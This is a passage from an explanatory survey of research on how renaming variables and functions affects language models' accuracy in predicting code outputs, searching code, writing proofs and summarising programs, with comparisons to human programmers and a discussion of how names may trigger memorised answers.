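The losses on CRUXEval were similarly small, at most 1.8 points. Renaming was one of the three changes, so on its own it probably reduced these models' accuracy very little. The models wrote 1.6 to 2.4 times as much to reach their answers, but some of the extra text may come from checking the dead code, so it doesn't measure the effort caused by new names. Scores this close to 100% are also weak evidence about harder programs, where a model might run out of space for its working or lose track of it.

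Reasoning models handled false text less well than missing names. A plausible but wrong hint in a comment lowered o3-mini's LiveCodeBench score by 28.4 points at high effort, but lowered DeepSeek-R1's by only 0.6. In one case, QwQ-32B found the correct output early, then reached the wrong hint and rechecked its work repeatedly, eventually writing "Hmm" more than 12,000 times. The model produced runaway answers like this, each over 32,000 tokens long, on 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions.

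### GPT-5 and other models from 2025

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TREAT*, applied the CodeCrash changes to newer models, using problems from two other programming sites, GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank. Under the combined change to the code, the seven reasoning models lost an average of 2.6% of their original scores, and the nine models that answered directly lost 14.9%. Here are some of the results:

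| Model | How it answered | Original score | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 99.5 | +0.5% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 99.0 | −0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 100.0 | −1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 98.1 | −1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 94.7 | −8.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Directly | 85.6 | −7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Directly | 78.8 | −12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Directly | 72.6 | −21.2% |

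The printed scores all fit a test of 208 questions. If the test was that long, GPT-5 gained one correct answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost two, and Claude Sonnet 4 lost about 17, which is too many to dismiss as noise. DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are useful to compare because DeepSeek built R1 by training a V3 base model to reason. V3 lost a fifth of its score, while R1 lost almost nothing.

Gao and colleagues write that all the models did substantially worse, but GPT-5's average change across the four kinds of alteration, which include misleading comments and hints, was zero.

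The experiment doesn't show how much GPT-5 relies on function names, because Gao and colleagues had masked those names in the original programs too. Renaming therefore changed only the other names, as on CRUXEval. On LiveCodeBench, where function names carry meaning, the drop for models that answer directly was more than three times as large as on CRUXEval.

### Fourteen models with borrowed names

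Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tried a different kind of renaming on CRUXEval. They collected identifiers from 50 popular Python projects and assigned them at random, choosing common names more often than rare ones. The new names were familiar words that didn't fit the code, so a drop is less likely to come from the names looking strange, which was a problem with the look-alike strings Le and colleagues used.

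All 14 models lost accuracy, by 4.3 points on average. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original names | Borrowed names | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9 | 34.6 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | 66.1 | 61.3 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6 | 66.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 93.9 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 98.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 75.8 | 23.5 |

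The average depends heavily on GPT-5.2. The other 13 models lost an average of 2.8 points, close to the 2.4 that Lam and colleagues measured on the same benchmark with different models and different new names. Two independent experiments therefore found that variable names have a small effect on CRUXEval scores. For eight of the 14 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, the drop was not statistically significant.

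Training a model to reason did not always shrink the drop. The distilled 8B model is Llama 3.1 8B after further training on the output of DeepSeek-R1. That training raised its score on the original programs by 28 points, but renaming lowered its score by slightly more points than it lowered Llama's. As a share of the original score, the loss was about the same, at 7% for the distilled model and 9% for Llama. General ability, as well as writing out steps, may therefore explain why renaming barely affects the largest reasoning models.

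### A stricter measure of understanding

Spiess and colleagues also changed the inputs while leaving the programs alone. For 684 of the functions they generated ten new inputs each, and they introduced a strict measure of robustness: the share of programs for which a model gets every one of those inputs right. For a set of programs $P$ with $n$ inputs each,

$$\text{strict robustness} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\;\prod_{i=1}^{n} c_{p,i}$$

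where $c_{p,i}$ is 1 if the model's answer for input $i$ of program $p$ is correct and 0 otherwise. A single wrong answer makes the whole product 0. If a model gets `total` right on nine lists of prices and wrong on the tenth, its ordinary accuracy on the function is 90%, but the function adds nothing to the strict score.

The test is this strict because someone who understands a function should be able to work out its result for any reasonable input. Gemini 3 Pro passed it on 97.2% of the programs, GPT-5 Nano on 82.8% and GPT-5.2 on 56.1%.

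GPT-5.2 answered 79.6% of the new inputs correctly, and its mistakes were concentrated in particular programs. It got all ten inputs right for 56% of the programs and was right only about half the time on the rest. If its mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have got all ten right for only about 10% of the programs ($0.796^{10} \approx 0.10$).

The strict measure doesn't test the effect of names, which stay the same throughout. It is relevant because GPT-5.2 had almost the same trouble with new inputs as with new names.

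### Why did GPT-5.2 fall?

Spiess and colleagues changed the CRUXEval test in several ways, and GPT-5.2 fell to nearly the same level each time. The scores are in per cent:

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1 | 96.8 | 99.1 |
| Only the inputs | 79.6 | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| Only the prompt | 76.2 | 97.1 | 99.4 |
| The prompt and the inputs | 76.0 | 96.9 | 99.3 |
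| Only the names | 75.8 | 93.9 | 98.4 |
| Only the code's structure | 76.4 | 87.9 | 95.8 |

The first four rows cover the 684 programs with ten new inputs. The last two rows come from a separate comparison, in which the models scored 99.2%, 97.2% and 99.2% on the unchanged programs. The structural changes included swapping operands and turning `for` loops into `while` loops.

In the third row, GPT-5.2 received the same programs, names and inputs as before, and only the surrounding instructions changed. It lost 23 points, about as much as the 23.5 it lost from renaming. Losing the original names therefore can't explain the drops in general, and the renaming drop isn't a reliable measure of how much GPT-5.2 relies on names.

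GPT-5.2's score of 76% is about what one would expect of a strong model that answers directly. In the direct-answer test by Lam and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 71% on CRUXEval's original programs, while the reasoning models scored between 93% and 98%. GPT-5.2's 99% on the unchanged test may therefore be more puzzling than its fall to 76%.

GPT-5.2 may have memorised the benchmark. CRUXEval and its answers have been public since 2024, and Spiess and colleagues used its published prompt, so the unchanged test repeated public text almost word for word. If the model had memorised that text with its answers, any alteration might have disrupted its recall and left it to work out the outputs itself. This would explain why such different alterations led to such similar scores. The third row is again hard to explain, because the program and the input, which identify an item,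 were both still there. Recall would have to be so fragile that new instructions could prevent it.

The models' settings may also have affected the results. Spiess and colleagues called the models through their programming interfaces (APIs) with the default settings, as they say developers often do. One such setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Terra on one test ranged from 7.3% to 97.0% depending on the effort level. If GPT-5.2's default allowed little or no reasoning and GPT-5 Nano's allowed more, that could explain why the smaller model did better on the altered tests. But a setting that stayed the same in every run can't explain why GPT-5.2 scored 99% in only one of them. Either the amount of reasoning varied from run to run, or something else, such as recall, raised the score on the unchanged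 test.

Prompt sensitivity certainly caused some of the drop. The new prompt told the models to analyse types and values strictly and to report an error if the program would raise one, and it gave an example of such an error. On a separate set of inputs that do make programs fail, just mentioning errors in the prompt raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 14.8% to 80.6%. But on ordinary inputs, in about 4% of the cases the model had previously got right, the full new prompt led it to predict an error that would not occur. Spiess and colleagues could not explain the remaining losses. The new prompt also doesn't account for the drops after the inputs or names changed, because those runs used the original prompt. The new inputs were not harder in general, since Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano handled them as well as the old ones.

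Spiess and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Nano may be a compressed version of GPT-5, and that compression can make a model less prone to overfitting. This is a guess about how OpenAI built the model, and it addresses Nano's robustness but not the stranger finding that new instructions hurt GPT-5.2's performance so much. They also note that their program for extracting answers may have misread some of them. The same program worked well for the other two models, but reading a sample of GPT-5.2's failed answers would be an easy check.

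Several experiments could separate these explanations:

1. Researchers could repeat all the runs at the same fixed effort level and record how many reasoning tokens each answer used. If GPT-5.2 still scored 99% on the unchanged test with no reasoning at all, and 76% on the others, recall would be the likeliest cause. If the gap disappeared, varying amounts of reasoning would be.
2. They could write new functions in the style of CRUXEval, too recent to be in the model's training data, and use the original prompt. Recall predicts a score near 76% to 80%. A score near 99% would mean that the original prompt simply suits the model.
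3. They could check whether the same programs fail after each alteration. If they do, those are probably programs that GPT-5.2 can't solve at its default setting, and only the exact original text led it to the right answers.

A better measure of the renaming drop would compare scores on original and renamed programs under the new prompt. GPT-5.2 scores 76.2% on the original programs with that prompt, but Spiess and colleagues don't report its score on the renamed ones. If the two scores were about the same, the names would make almost no difference, despite the 23.5-point drop under the original prompt.

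### Proofs with random names

All of these tests ask for the output of a short function. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, applied renaming to a task that requires a whole proof. The problems come from the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to use Lean 4, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Players start from a few axioms about counting numbers and prove facts about addition, multiplication and order, using earlier results to prove later ones.

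Li's Obfuscated Natural Number Game consists of 68 of these problems with altered names. Words such as `add` and `succ` (short for "successor", the next number) give way to strings of random characters. A noise level $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the probability $P$ of replacing each character:

$$P = \lambda^{2.5}$$

At $\lambda = 0.4$, about one character in ten changes, and at $\lambda = 1$ none of the original name remains. The prompt lists the definitions, the earlier theorems and the permitted proof steps under their new names, so the model has all the information it needs. Each model tried to prove every theorem five times at each of six noise levels, and the Lean compiler checked the proofs.

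GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did significantly worse on the renamed problems. Li found no significant change in accuracy for the three models he classes as reasoning models: GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. This fits the output prediction results, but his test doesn't establish his conclusion that the reasoning models "maintain the same accuracy". With only 68 problems, the experiment could easily have missed a small drop. For GPT-5 the p-value was 0.086, meaning that differences at least this large would occur about 9% of the time if the names had no effect.

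All five models took longer with the new names. Li suggests that they had to search more intensively to make sense of the unfamiliar terms. But he measured the time from sending the request to receiving the answer, so part of the delay could come from writing the answer. Random strings usually break into more tokens than ordinary words, and a proof full of them takes longer to write even if the reasoning is the same. A count of the reasoning steps would be better evidence of a more intensive search.

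As in output prediction, lost hints or lost recall could explain the lower accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. The models may also have miscopied names, since a proof fails if one character in a theorem's name is wrong. The compiler's error messages could help identify these mistakes, because an unknown name produces a different error from a faulty step in the argument. Li points out that the renamed game keeps the structure of ordinary arithmetic, so a model could in principle recognise it, although none mentioned this.

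### Models from 2026

The near-zero drops of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both come from short functions without meaningful function names, so names may still matter to recent models. Misleading names can also cause a different kind of problem from missing ones. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) examined whether reasoning models, like people, tend to misread code confidently when its names are false, and found that disruptive renaming led to more errors made with high confidence. A user can't rely on the model's confidence to spot such errors.

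Renaming can also hurt a recent model's performance much more when the model has to write something instead of tracing a few lines. *ALIAS* (October 2026) studied specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing how systems behave, and found that renaming lowered the correctness of Claude Opus 4.8's work by about a third.

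## When is a name fair evidence about a program?

A drop in score after renaming shows that a model used the names, which can be reasonable. Names are often accurate, programmers rely on them too, and some questions about a program are impossible to answer without them. A model makes a mistake when it keeps relying on a name even though the code contradicts it. Testing for this mistake requires misleading names, because neutral names don't suggest anything for the code to contradict.

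### What names add for a careful reader

The function `total`, which skips prices of 10 or less, returns the same result whatever its name is, but the name matters to anyone deciding whether it has a bug. The filter looks like a mistake in a function named `total`, but the same code is correct if the function is named `total_over_10`. A bug is a mismatch between what code does and what its author wanted, and the operations are evidence only of what the code does.

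The difference can be written as a condition on probabilities. Let $c$ be the code without its names (together with any input), $n$ the names, and $y$ the right answer to a question. If the code settles the question, then

$$p(y \mid c, n) = p(y \mid c)$$

and the names add nothing for a reader who has fully worked out the code. This holds for output prediction. It fails for questions about purpose, where a reader who ignored the names would be throwing away evidence. Even where it holds, a good name can save work by suggesting what to look for.

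Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, measured that saving. They asked 88 Java programmers to find errors in short classes with either brief names, such as `input`, or more descriptive ones, such as `notConverted`. With descriptive names, programmers found errors in the code's behaviour, such as a method that put each word in lower case instead of capitalising it, about 30 seconds (14%) faster on average. The result only just reached statistical significance, and the benefit appeared mainly among the more experienced half, whose average time fell from 208 to 160 seconds. The names made no measurable difference when programmers looked for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket.

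Names can also work as a rough filter. Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, searched about 73,500 Java methods from open-source projects for seven well-known algorithms. Their simplest filter looked for words such as "bubble" and "sort", or for several common variable names together. It kept 96% of the real implementations and discarded 72% of all methods, but only about 13% of the methods it kept were real implementations. Finding the expected words was therefore weak evidence for a match, partly because real implementations were so rare in the collection, but not finding them was strong evidence against one.

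### When names mislead programmers

People also make the mistake that researchers look for in models, which is relying on names instead of reasoning about the program. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson hid the names of six methods from widely used Java libraries and asked nine professional developers to explain what the methods did. Some developers saw the original variable names from the start, while others began with single letters and got the real names in two stages.

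The original names clearly helped with three of the methods. Developers who had them took 2 to 7 minutes to understand a method that finds the first of several possible substrings, compared with 12.5 to 22 minutes for those who started with letters instead.

For two other methods, the original names did harm. One method replaces individual characters, so searching "hello" for `el` with the replacement `ip` gives "hippo". Its parameters are named `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, and two of the four developers who saw those names from the start concluded that it replaces one whole string with another, which would give "hiplo". Everyone who started with single-letter names got it right. In the other method, an integer was named `targetSting`, a misspelling of "target string". One developer who saw the original names gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer, while everyone who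 started with single-letter names succeeded.

Avidan and Feitelson did not choose these methods for their bad names, so misleading names are probably not rare in real code. The groups were very small, though, and the developers who started with letters did eventually see the names. Studying the operations first may have protected them, because they could then check the names against what they had learned.

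### Informative, neutral and misleading names

The Face/Off experiments by Shen and colleagues test whether models make that check. For each program, they prepared versions with similar names, neutral placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, and misleading names taken from a different, randomly chosen program. The study dates from September 2026, but its large models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and GPT-4o-mini) are all from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current models.

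Two of the four tasks were code search and one-sentence summaries. In matching, the models decided whether a description fitted a function, and in completion they finished a partly written one. These are some of the scores:

| Task | Model | Original names | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching (accuracy, %) | GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Matching (accuracy, %) | Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
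| Search (mean reciprocal rank × 100) | Text-embedding-3 | 91.5 | 72.2 | 47.2 |
| Search (mean reciprocal rank × 100) | GraphCodeBERT | 94.0 | 79.8 | 45.8 |
| Summary (word overlap with a reference) | GPT-4o-mini | 17.8 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Completion (pass@1, %) | GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 83.9 | 73.2 |
| Completion (pass@1, %) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 57.5 |

On every task, every model scored lowest with misleading names. Neutral names usually lowered scores less, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 completed slightly more functions correctly with them than with the original names.

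Not all of these drops count against the models. In the completion task, the model saw only the function's first line and the start of its body, with no description of what the function should do. Shen and colleagues took a function that computes the mean absolute deviation of a list and renamed it `even_odd_count`. GPT-3.5 then wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers. The model did overlook a conflict, because the existing line computed an average, which didn't fit that purpose. But an unfinished function can be completed in more than one way, and the name was the closest thing the model had to an instruction.

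Library function names differ from other names because they identify code that exists elsewhere. The main experiments did not change these names. In a further test, Shen and colleagues added a line that gave each external function a new local name, so the original name appeared only once rather than at every use. Accuracy on the matching task fell by another 2 to 4 points, after allowing for the effect of adding a line. A library function's name is good evidence for a model to rely on, since the function's own code isn't in the model's input.

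### Do wrong answers follow the false name?

A lower score could mean that a misleading name simply confused the model. To find out whether models adopted the false meaning, Shen and colleagues showed them a function with two descriptions. One was correct, and the other belonged to the program that had supplied the misleading names. The models chose the correct description this often, in per cent:

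| Model | Original names | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

The study's best evidence of over-reliance on names comes from comparing neutral names with misleading ones. With neutral names, three of the models almost always chose the correct description, so the rest of the code contained enough information to identify it. With misleading names, the same models chose the false description for a fifth to a quarter of the functions.

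The result also casts doubt on what the matching task measures. With neutral names, GPT-4o-mini accepted only 59% of the correct descriptions when it had to answer yes or no, yet it almost always ranked the correct description above a wrong one, so it could evidently identify what the functions were about. It may have rejected correct descriptions because the code no longer supported every detail, which would be reasonable.

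Summaries also moved partway towards the false meaning. They were closer to the description of the program that had supplied the names than to a random description, but closest to the correct one.

### Can a score survive without working code?

Shen and colleagues also scrambled programs before asking GPT-3.5 to summarise them. The summaries scored 18.8 for the intact programs and 15.0 for the same words and symbols in random order. Working code with neutral names also scored 15.0, so replacing the names lowered the score as much as scrambling the program until it could not run.

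That result reflects the scoring more than the model. The score counts words shared with a one-sentence reference, so a summary can do fairly well by mentioning the right topic, and a jumble still contains the topic words. Shen and colleagues saw no similar pattern in the other tasks. A drop in this score after renaming is therefore weak evidence that a model misunderstood what the code does. The same caution applies to the drop in GPT-4o's summary scores that Le and colleagues reported, although they used a language model as the judge instead of counting words.

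Another version consistently swapped the names within each program, so the program still worked. The score was 16.9, better than with neutral names, even though every name was in the wrong place. Again, the right words seem to have helped regardless of what they named.

### Can prompts or training reduce the effect?

If models follow false names only because they don't expect them, a warning should help. Shen and colleagues tried adding examples of renamed code with correct summaries to the prompt. They also tried warning the models that names might have been altered and telling them to substitute neutral names before answering. Several scores on code with misleading names improved, but scores were still lower than with the original names.

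For the small models, they changed the training data instead. Training on programs with neutral names produced these changes in summary scores:

| Model | Original names | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 19.5 → 18.5 | 13.8 → 15.8 | 9.8 → 13.8 |
| CodeT5 | 22.6 → 20.9 | 16.8 → 19.2 | 11.7 → 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 22.2 → 20.7 | 13.6 → 17.9 | 12.3 → 16.0 |

Shen and colleagues conclude from the remaining gaps that the overemphasis on names is "entrenched". But even a perfect reader couldn't close the gap between misleading and original names, because rejecting a false name doesn't reveal the true one. The neutral-name score is a fairer target. Training cut the gap between neutral-name and misleading-name scores from 3.9 points to 2.0 for CodeBERT, but narrowed it only a little for CodeT5. The gap widened slightly for DeepSeek-Coder, because its neutral-name score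 improved more than its misleading-name score. Training made all three models better at reading code without informative names, but lowered their scores on ordinary code by 1 to 2 points.

### When the code already contains the answer

Names should matter less when the answer is plain from the code. Shen and colleagues checked this with type inference, in which the model has to say what kind of value a variable holds, such as a number, a piece of text or a list. They chose 317 variables whose type was clear from nearby code. In a line such as `x = []`, for example, `x` must be a list. They then changed only that variable's name:

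| Model | Original name | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2 | 90.2 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6 | 79.5 | 84.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.5 | 88.3 | 89.0 |

Replacing the original names never changed the results by a statistically significant amount. GPT-4o-mini even did better with misleading names than with neutral ones. The models evidently don't rely on names alone when better evidence is readily available.

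A weakness of this comparison is that the researchers changed only one local name here, but changed all of them at once in the other tasks. The effect might be smaller because the question was easier or because the change was smaller. Renaming every variable in the same 317 programs would show which.

### Searching code without its names

Names are useful in code search because programmers search by purpose. *CLARC* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a code search test built from 1,245 C and C++ functions. Language models wrote a description of each function and were instructed not to mention its identifiers. The search models, which don't write out any reasoning, then converted each description and function into a list of numbers and ranked the functions by their similarity to each description.

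Wang and colleagues tried neutral placeholders that still showed what kind of thing each name referred to, such as `func_a`, as well as random names. They grouped the functions by what else they depended on. These are the results for two commercial models, as mean reciprocal rank × 100:

| Model | What the function uses | Original names | Neutral | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage-code-3 | Standard library only | 86.9 | 84.2 | 80.7 |
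| Voyage-code-3 | The project's own data types | 92.1 | 77.2 | 69.4 |
| Voyage-code-3 | Helper functions, included in the text | 85.4 | 58.6 | 61.2 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-large | Standard library only | 80.2 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-large | The project's own data types | 81.7 | 37.1 | 27.6 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-large | Helper functions, included in the text | 78.8 | 29.4 | 28.6 |

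In the first row, where functions used only the standard library, neutral names lowered the scores of three recent models (Voyage-code-3, Nomic-emb-code and OASIS) by less than 3 points each. These models could apparently find a function from its operations when the operations made its purpose clear. This doesn't fit well with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that search models depend on names "rather than code semantics".

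The larger drops in the second group can be explained by missing information rather than a weakness in the models. A data type is a project's own definition of a kind of record, such as a network packet or a bank account. The functions in this group average 13 lines, about the same as in the first, which leaves little room for these definitions. After renaming, a function that reads two fields of a `class_d` could be about almost anything, and no reader could recover the lost information from the function alone.

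A drop in score is harder to justify in the third group, because the text includes the helper functions. Voyage-code-3 still lost 27 points with neutral names. It may rely too heavily on names in these samples, or it may have trouble with their length, which averages about 70 lines.

Further training on neutral names didn't solve the problem. It raised the score of CodeT5+, an older and weaker model, from 40.2 to 72.7 on renamed functions in the first group, but to only 38.7 in the second, compared with 60.6 on the originals. OASIS, which was already strong, mostly got worse. If the missing information isn't in the functions, more training on similar functions can't supply it.

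### Renaming can improve a score

The algorithm-recognition study shows the opposite effect. After the filtering tests, Neumüller and colleagues gave each method to three language models from 2024 and asked how likely the method was to implement a particular algorithm. They then repeated the test with random names.

They measured precision, the share of the methods a model picked that were real implementations, and recall, the share of the real implementations that it picked. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high. All figures are percentages, averaged over the seven algorithms:

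| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60 → 65 | 92 → 88 | 68 → 71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67 → 79 | 80 → 84 | 70 → 79 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 59 → 76 | 90 → 85 | 67 → 77 |

Renaming lowered recall by 4 to 5 points for GPT-4o mini and Mixtral, so the names had helped them find some real implementations. Neumüller and colleagues write that recall fell for all three models, but in their table Llama's rises by 4 points. Precision improved for every model, by up to 17 points. Neumüller and colleagues suggest that names such as `sort` had led the models to accept methods that sort in some other way or don't sort at all. That would be over-reliance, because a method's operations determine whether it is a bubble sort.

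The gain may be this large only in this collection. Candidate methods were found with text patterns before human judges labelled them, which may have favoured methods that look like the algorithm but don't implement it. In a collection with fewer lookalikes, renaming would remove fewer false alarms, and the lost recall could outweigh that benefit.

### Do models and people struggle with the same programs?

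In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested how people cope with renamed code by asking 50 computer science students to predict the outputs of short functions, ten in Python and ten in JavaScript. Each student answered 12 questions in a supervised online survey, with paper for rough work but without running any code. Some functions had neutral or misleading names, others had a deliberately tangled order of steps, and some had both neutral names and tangled steps.

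*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* reports how seven small language models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, did on the same 20 functions. The researchers tried 21 different prompts, including some that demanded a quick answer. These are the percentages of correct answers for the students and the two strongest models:

| Who answered | Language | Original names | Neutral | Misleading |
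|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | JavaScript | 43 | 21 | 26 |
| Students | Python | 38 | 53 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | JavaScript | 58 | 58 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | Python | 70 | 70 | 65 |
| SmolLM3 3B | JavaScript | 40 | 45 | 26 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Python | 50 | 43 | 42 |

Removing the original names halved the students' score in JavaScript but seemed to raise it in Python. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the Python names had encouraged hasty guesses. With about 60 answers in each cell, the Python gain could also be chance, though the JavaScript loss is less likely to be.

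The design may somewhat exaggerate the harm from misleading names. The versions with original or neutral variable names all called the function `myFunct`, while the misleading version gave it a false descriptive name. In Face/Off, changing a single function name hurt summaries more than changing a parameter or a local variable, so the false function name could account for much of the damage. Each model's score for a language also comes from only ten functions, however many prompts the researchers tried.

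When names were misleading, students' correct answers took longer than wrong ones in both languages, whereas under most other conditions correct answers were quicker. This fits the idea that some students noticed a conflict between the name and the code and went back to the code. The models showed no such pattern. On a second set of 50 functions with misleading names, their correct answers were slightly shorter than their wrong ones (962 tokens against 1,014).

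Models trained to reason tended to find the same programs hard as the students did. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* measures this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two groups order the programs identically by difficulty and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four reasoning models and no higher than 0.10 for the other three. But a model can share the students' difficulties and still be bad at the task. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation and got only about 6% of the original programs right.

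### Do misleading names cause confident errors?

A wrong answer is more dangerous if the model seems sure of it, so *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* uses the second set of functions to look for confident errors. It measures confidence in an answer by the average probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. A wrong answer counts as a confident error if this average is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the same model's other answers under the same conditions.

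The researchers expected trouble where the new names were far in meaning from the old ones, and where the model's uncertainty was concentrated on the names. They compared answers with high and low values of each:

| Answers to functions with misleading names | Number | Correct | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low on both measures | 202 | 31.7% | 5.0% |
| Names furthest in meaning from the originals | 450 | 33.1% | 6.9% |
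| Most uncertainty at names | 450 | 36.0% | 8.4% |
| High on both measures | 80 | 21.3% | 10.0% |

Confident errors made up 10% of answers in the last row (8 of 80) and 5% in the first (10 of 202), a difference that could easily be chance. Misleading names didn't generally make the models more confident in their wrong answers. Compared with neutral names, confidence in wrong answers rose on 24 of the 50 functions and fell on 26.

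The danger of confident errors is therefore plausible but poorly established, and these results come from models far weaker than current ones.

### Sorting tasks by the role of the name

For most tasks, names are part of the evidence if the right answer could differ between two programs that are identical except for their names. If the answer would be the same, names are a convenience when a good name would save some of the work of finding the answer, and irrelevant otherwise.

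| Role of the names | Examples | If neutral names lower the score | If answers follow a misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the evidence | Stating a program's purpose, finding a function whose data types are defined elsewhere, judging whether undocumented code has a bug | The model may have lost information it needed | A fault if the code shows that the name is wrong |
| A convenience | Predicting an output, recognising an algorithm, repairing code to meet a full specification | The model failed to get an answer that the code still contains | Over-reliance |
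| Irrelevant | Finding a missing bracket, giving the type of `x` after `x = []` | The model was distracted, or the renaming tool made a mistake | Over-reliance on an easy question |

A name's role depends on what else the model receives. If a model has to complete a function called `even_odd_count` without a description, the name is part of the evidence for what the function should do. Once the prompt fully describes the intended behaviour, the name is only a convenience, and a model that follows it when it conflicts with the description is making a mistake.

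Whether a name is fair evidence also depends on how the question is worded. The answer to "What does `total` return for this list?" is the same whatever the function is called. The answer to "What is `total` for?" depends partly on the name, and a good reply would mention both that the name suggests a sum of all the prices and that the code leaves some of them out.

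## How could a name trigger recall inside a language model?

A familiar name could lead a model to an answer in several ways, and each should produce different results when the names or the input change.

### How training links names to behaviour

For each token in the prompt, a language model looks up a list of numbers called an embedding. Layer after layer, the model updates these numbers with information from earlier tokens, using an operation called attention. At the end it calculates a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, describe how code models turn these scores into probabilities for the next token:

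$$P(x_{n+1} = i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The training text supplies the actual next token. The training program scores the model's prediction with $-\log P$, which is higher when the model gave that token a lower probability $P$. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token slightly more probable.

Suppose the training text contains `def total(prices):` followed by `return sum(prices)`. Training on this code makes `sum` a little more likely after text that contains `total`. The link between the word and the operation stays constant across thousands of differently written functions, so the model learns that "total" usually means adding everything up. But if one function appears many times in identical form, training also favours its exact wording, and the model can store the answer to a test such as `assert total([5, 12, 20]) == 37`.

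### Four routes from a name to an answer

In verbatim recall, the prompt matches a stored text closely enough for the model to continue it, and the model answers 32 because 32 comes after `==` in that text. The name is part of the match, so any new name makes recall less likely. If the input is changed to `[8, 15, 30]`, the model might still answer 32 instead of 45.

Problem recognition is more flexible. If `total` were a popular exercise, a model could apply the remembered rule to any input without following the loop. If someone raised the threshold in the code to 15, the model would still apply the old rule and make mistakes.

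Word association, the shortcut from the word "total" to an answer, doesn't depend on any particular program. It gives 37 for the old input and 53 for the new one.

Names can also make variables easier to track. To follow the loop, a model has to connect each use of `result` with its latest value, and familiar, distinct names may make this easier than `v2` and `v3` do. What the names mean doesn't matter here, so `count` would work about as well as `result`. A typical tracking mistake would be to return the last price, 20, instead of the sum.

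| Route | Original names, `[5, 12, 20]` | Neutral names | Misleading name `count_items` | Original names, `[8, 15, 30]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | 32 | Recall less likely | Recall less likely | Possibly still 32 |
| Problem recognition | 32 | Recognition less likely, unless the code gives the problem away | Recognition less likely, or the rule of another problem | 45 |
| Word association | 37 | No suggested answer | 3 | 53 |
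| Easier tracking | 32 | Some extra slips | Few extra slips if the names are distinct | 45 |

Word association has the most direct evidence, because researchers have changed the internal states of small models and seen the answers shift. Researchers also have direct evidence that models store code, but much less that names trigger its recall. They mostly infer from scores and the models' written explanations that names help models recognize problems and keep track of code more easily.

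### Stored code

Yang and colleagues counted text as memorised if it appears in the training data and some prompt makes the model produce it. They tested CodeParrot, a Python model with 1.5 billion parameters, because its training data is public. They gave it only the marker for the start of a text and collected 20,000 outputs of 512 tokens each. These contained 40,125 different snippets copied exactly from the training data. In a sample of 381 of these snippets, 277 included documentation, such as licence notices, and 239 included working code.

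Snippets that occurred more often in the training data tended to occur more often in the outputs. CodeParrot also memorised more than a smaller version, with 110 million parameters, that had the same design and training data. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) also found more memorisation in larger models, which had memorised most of what the smaller ones had.

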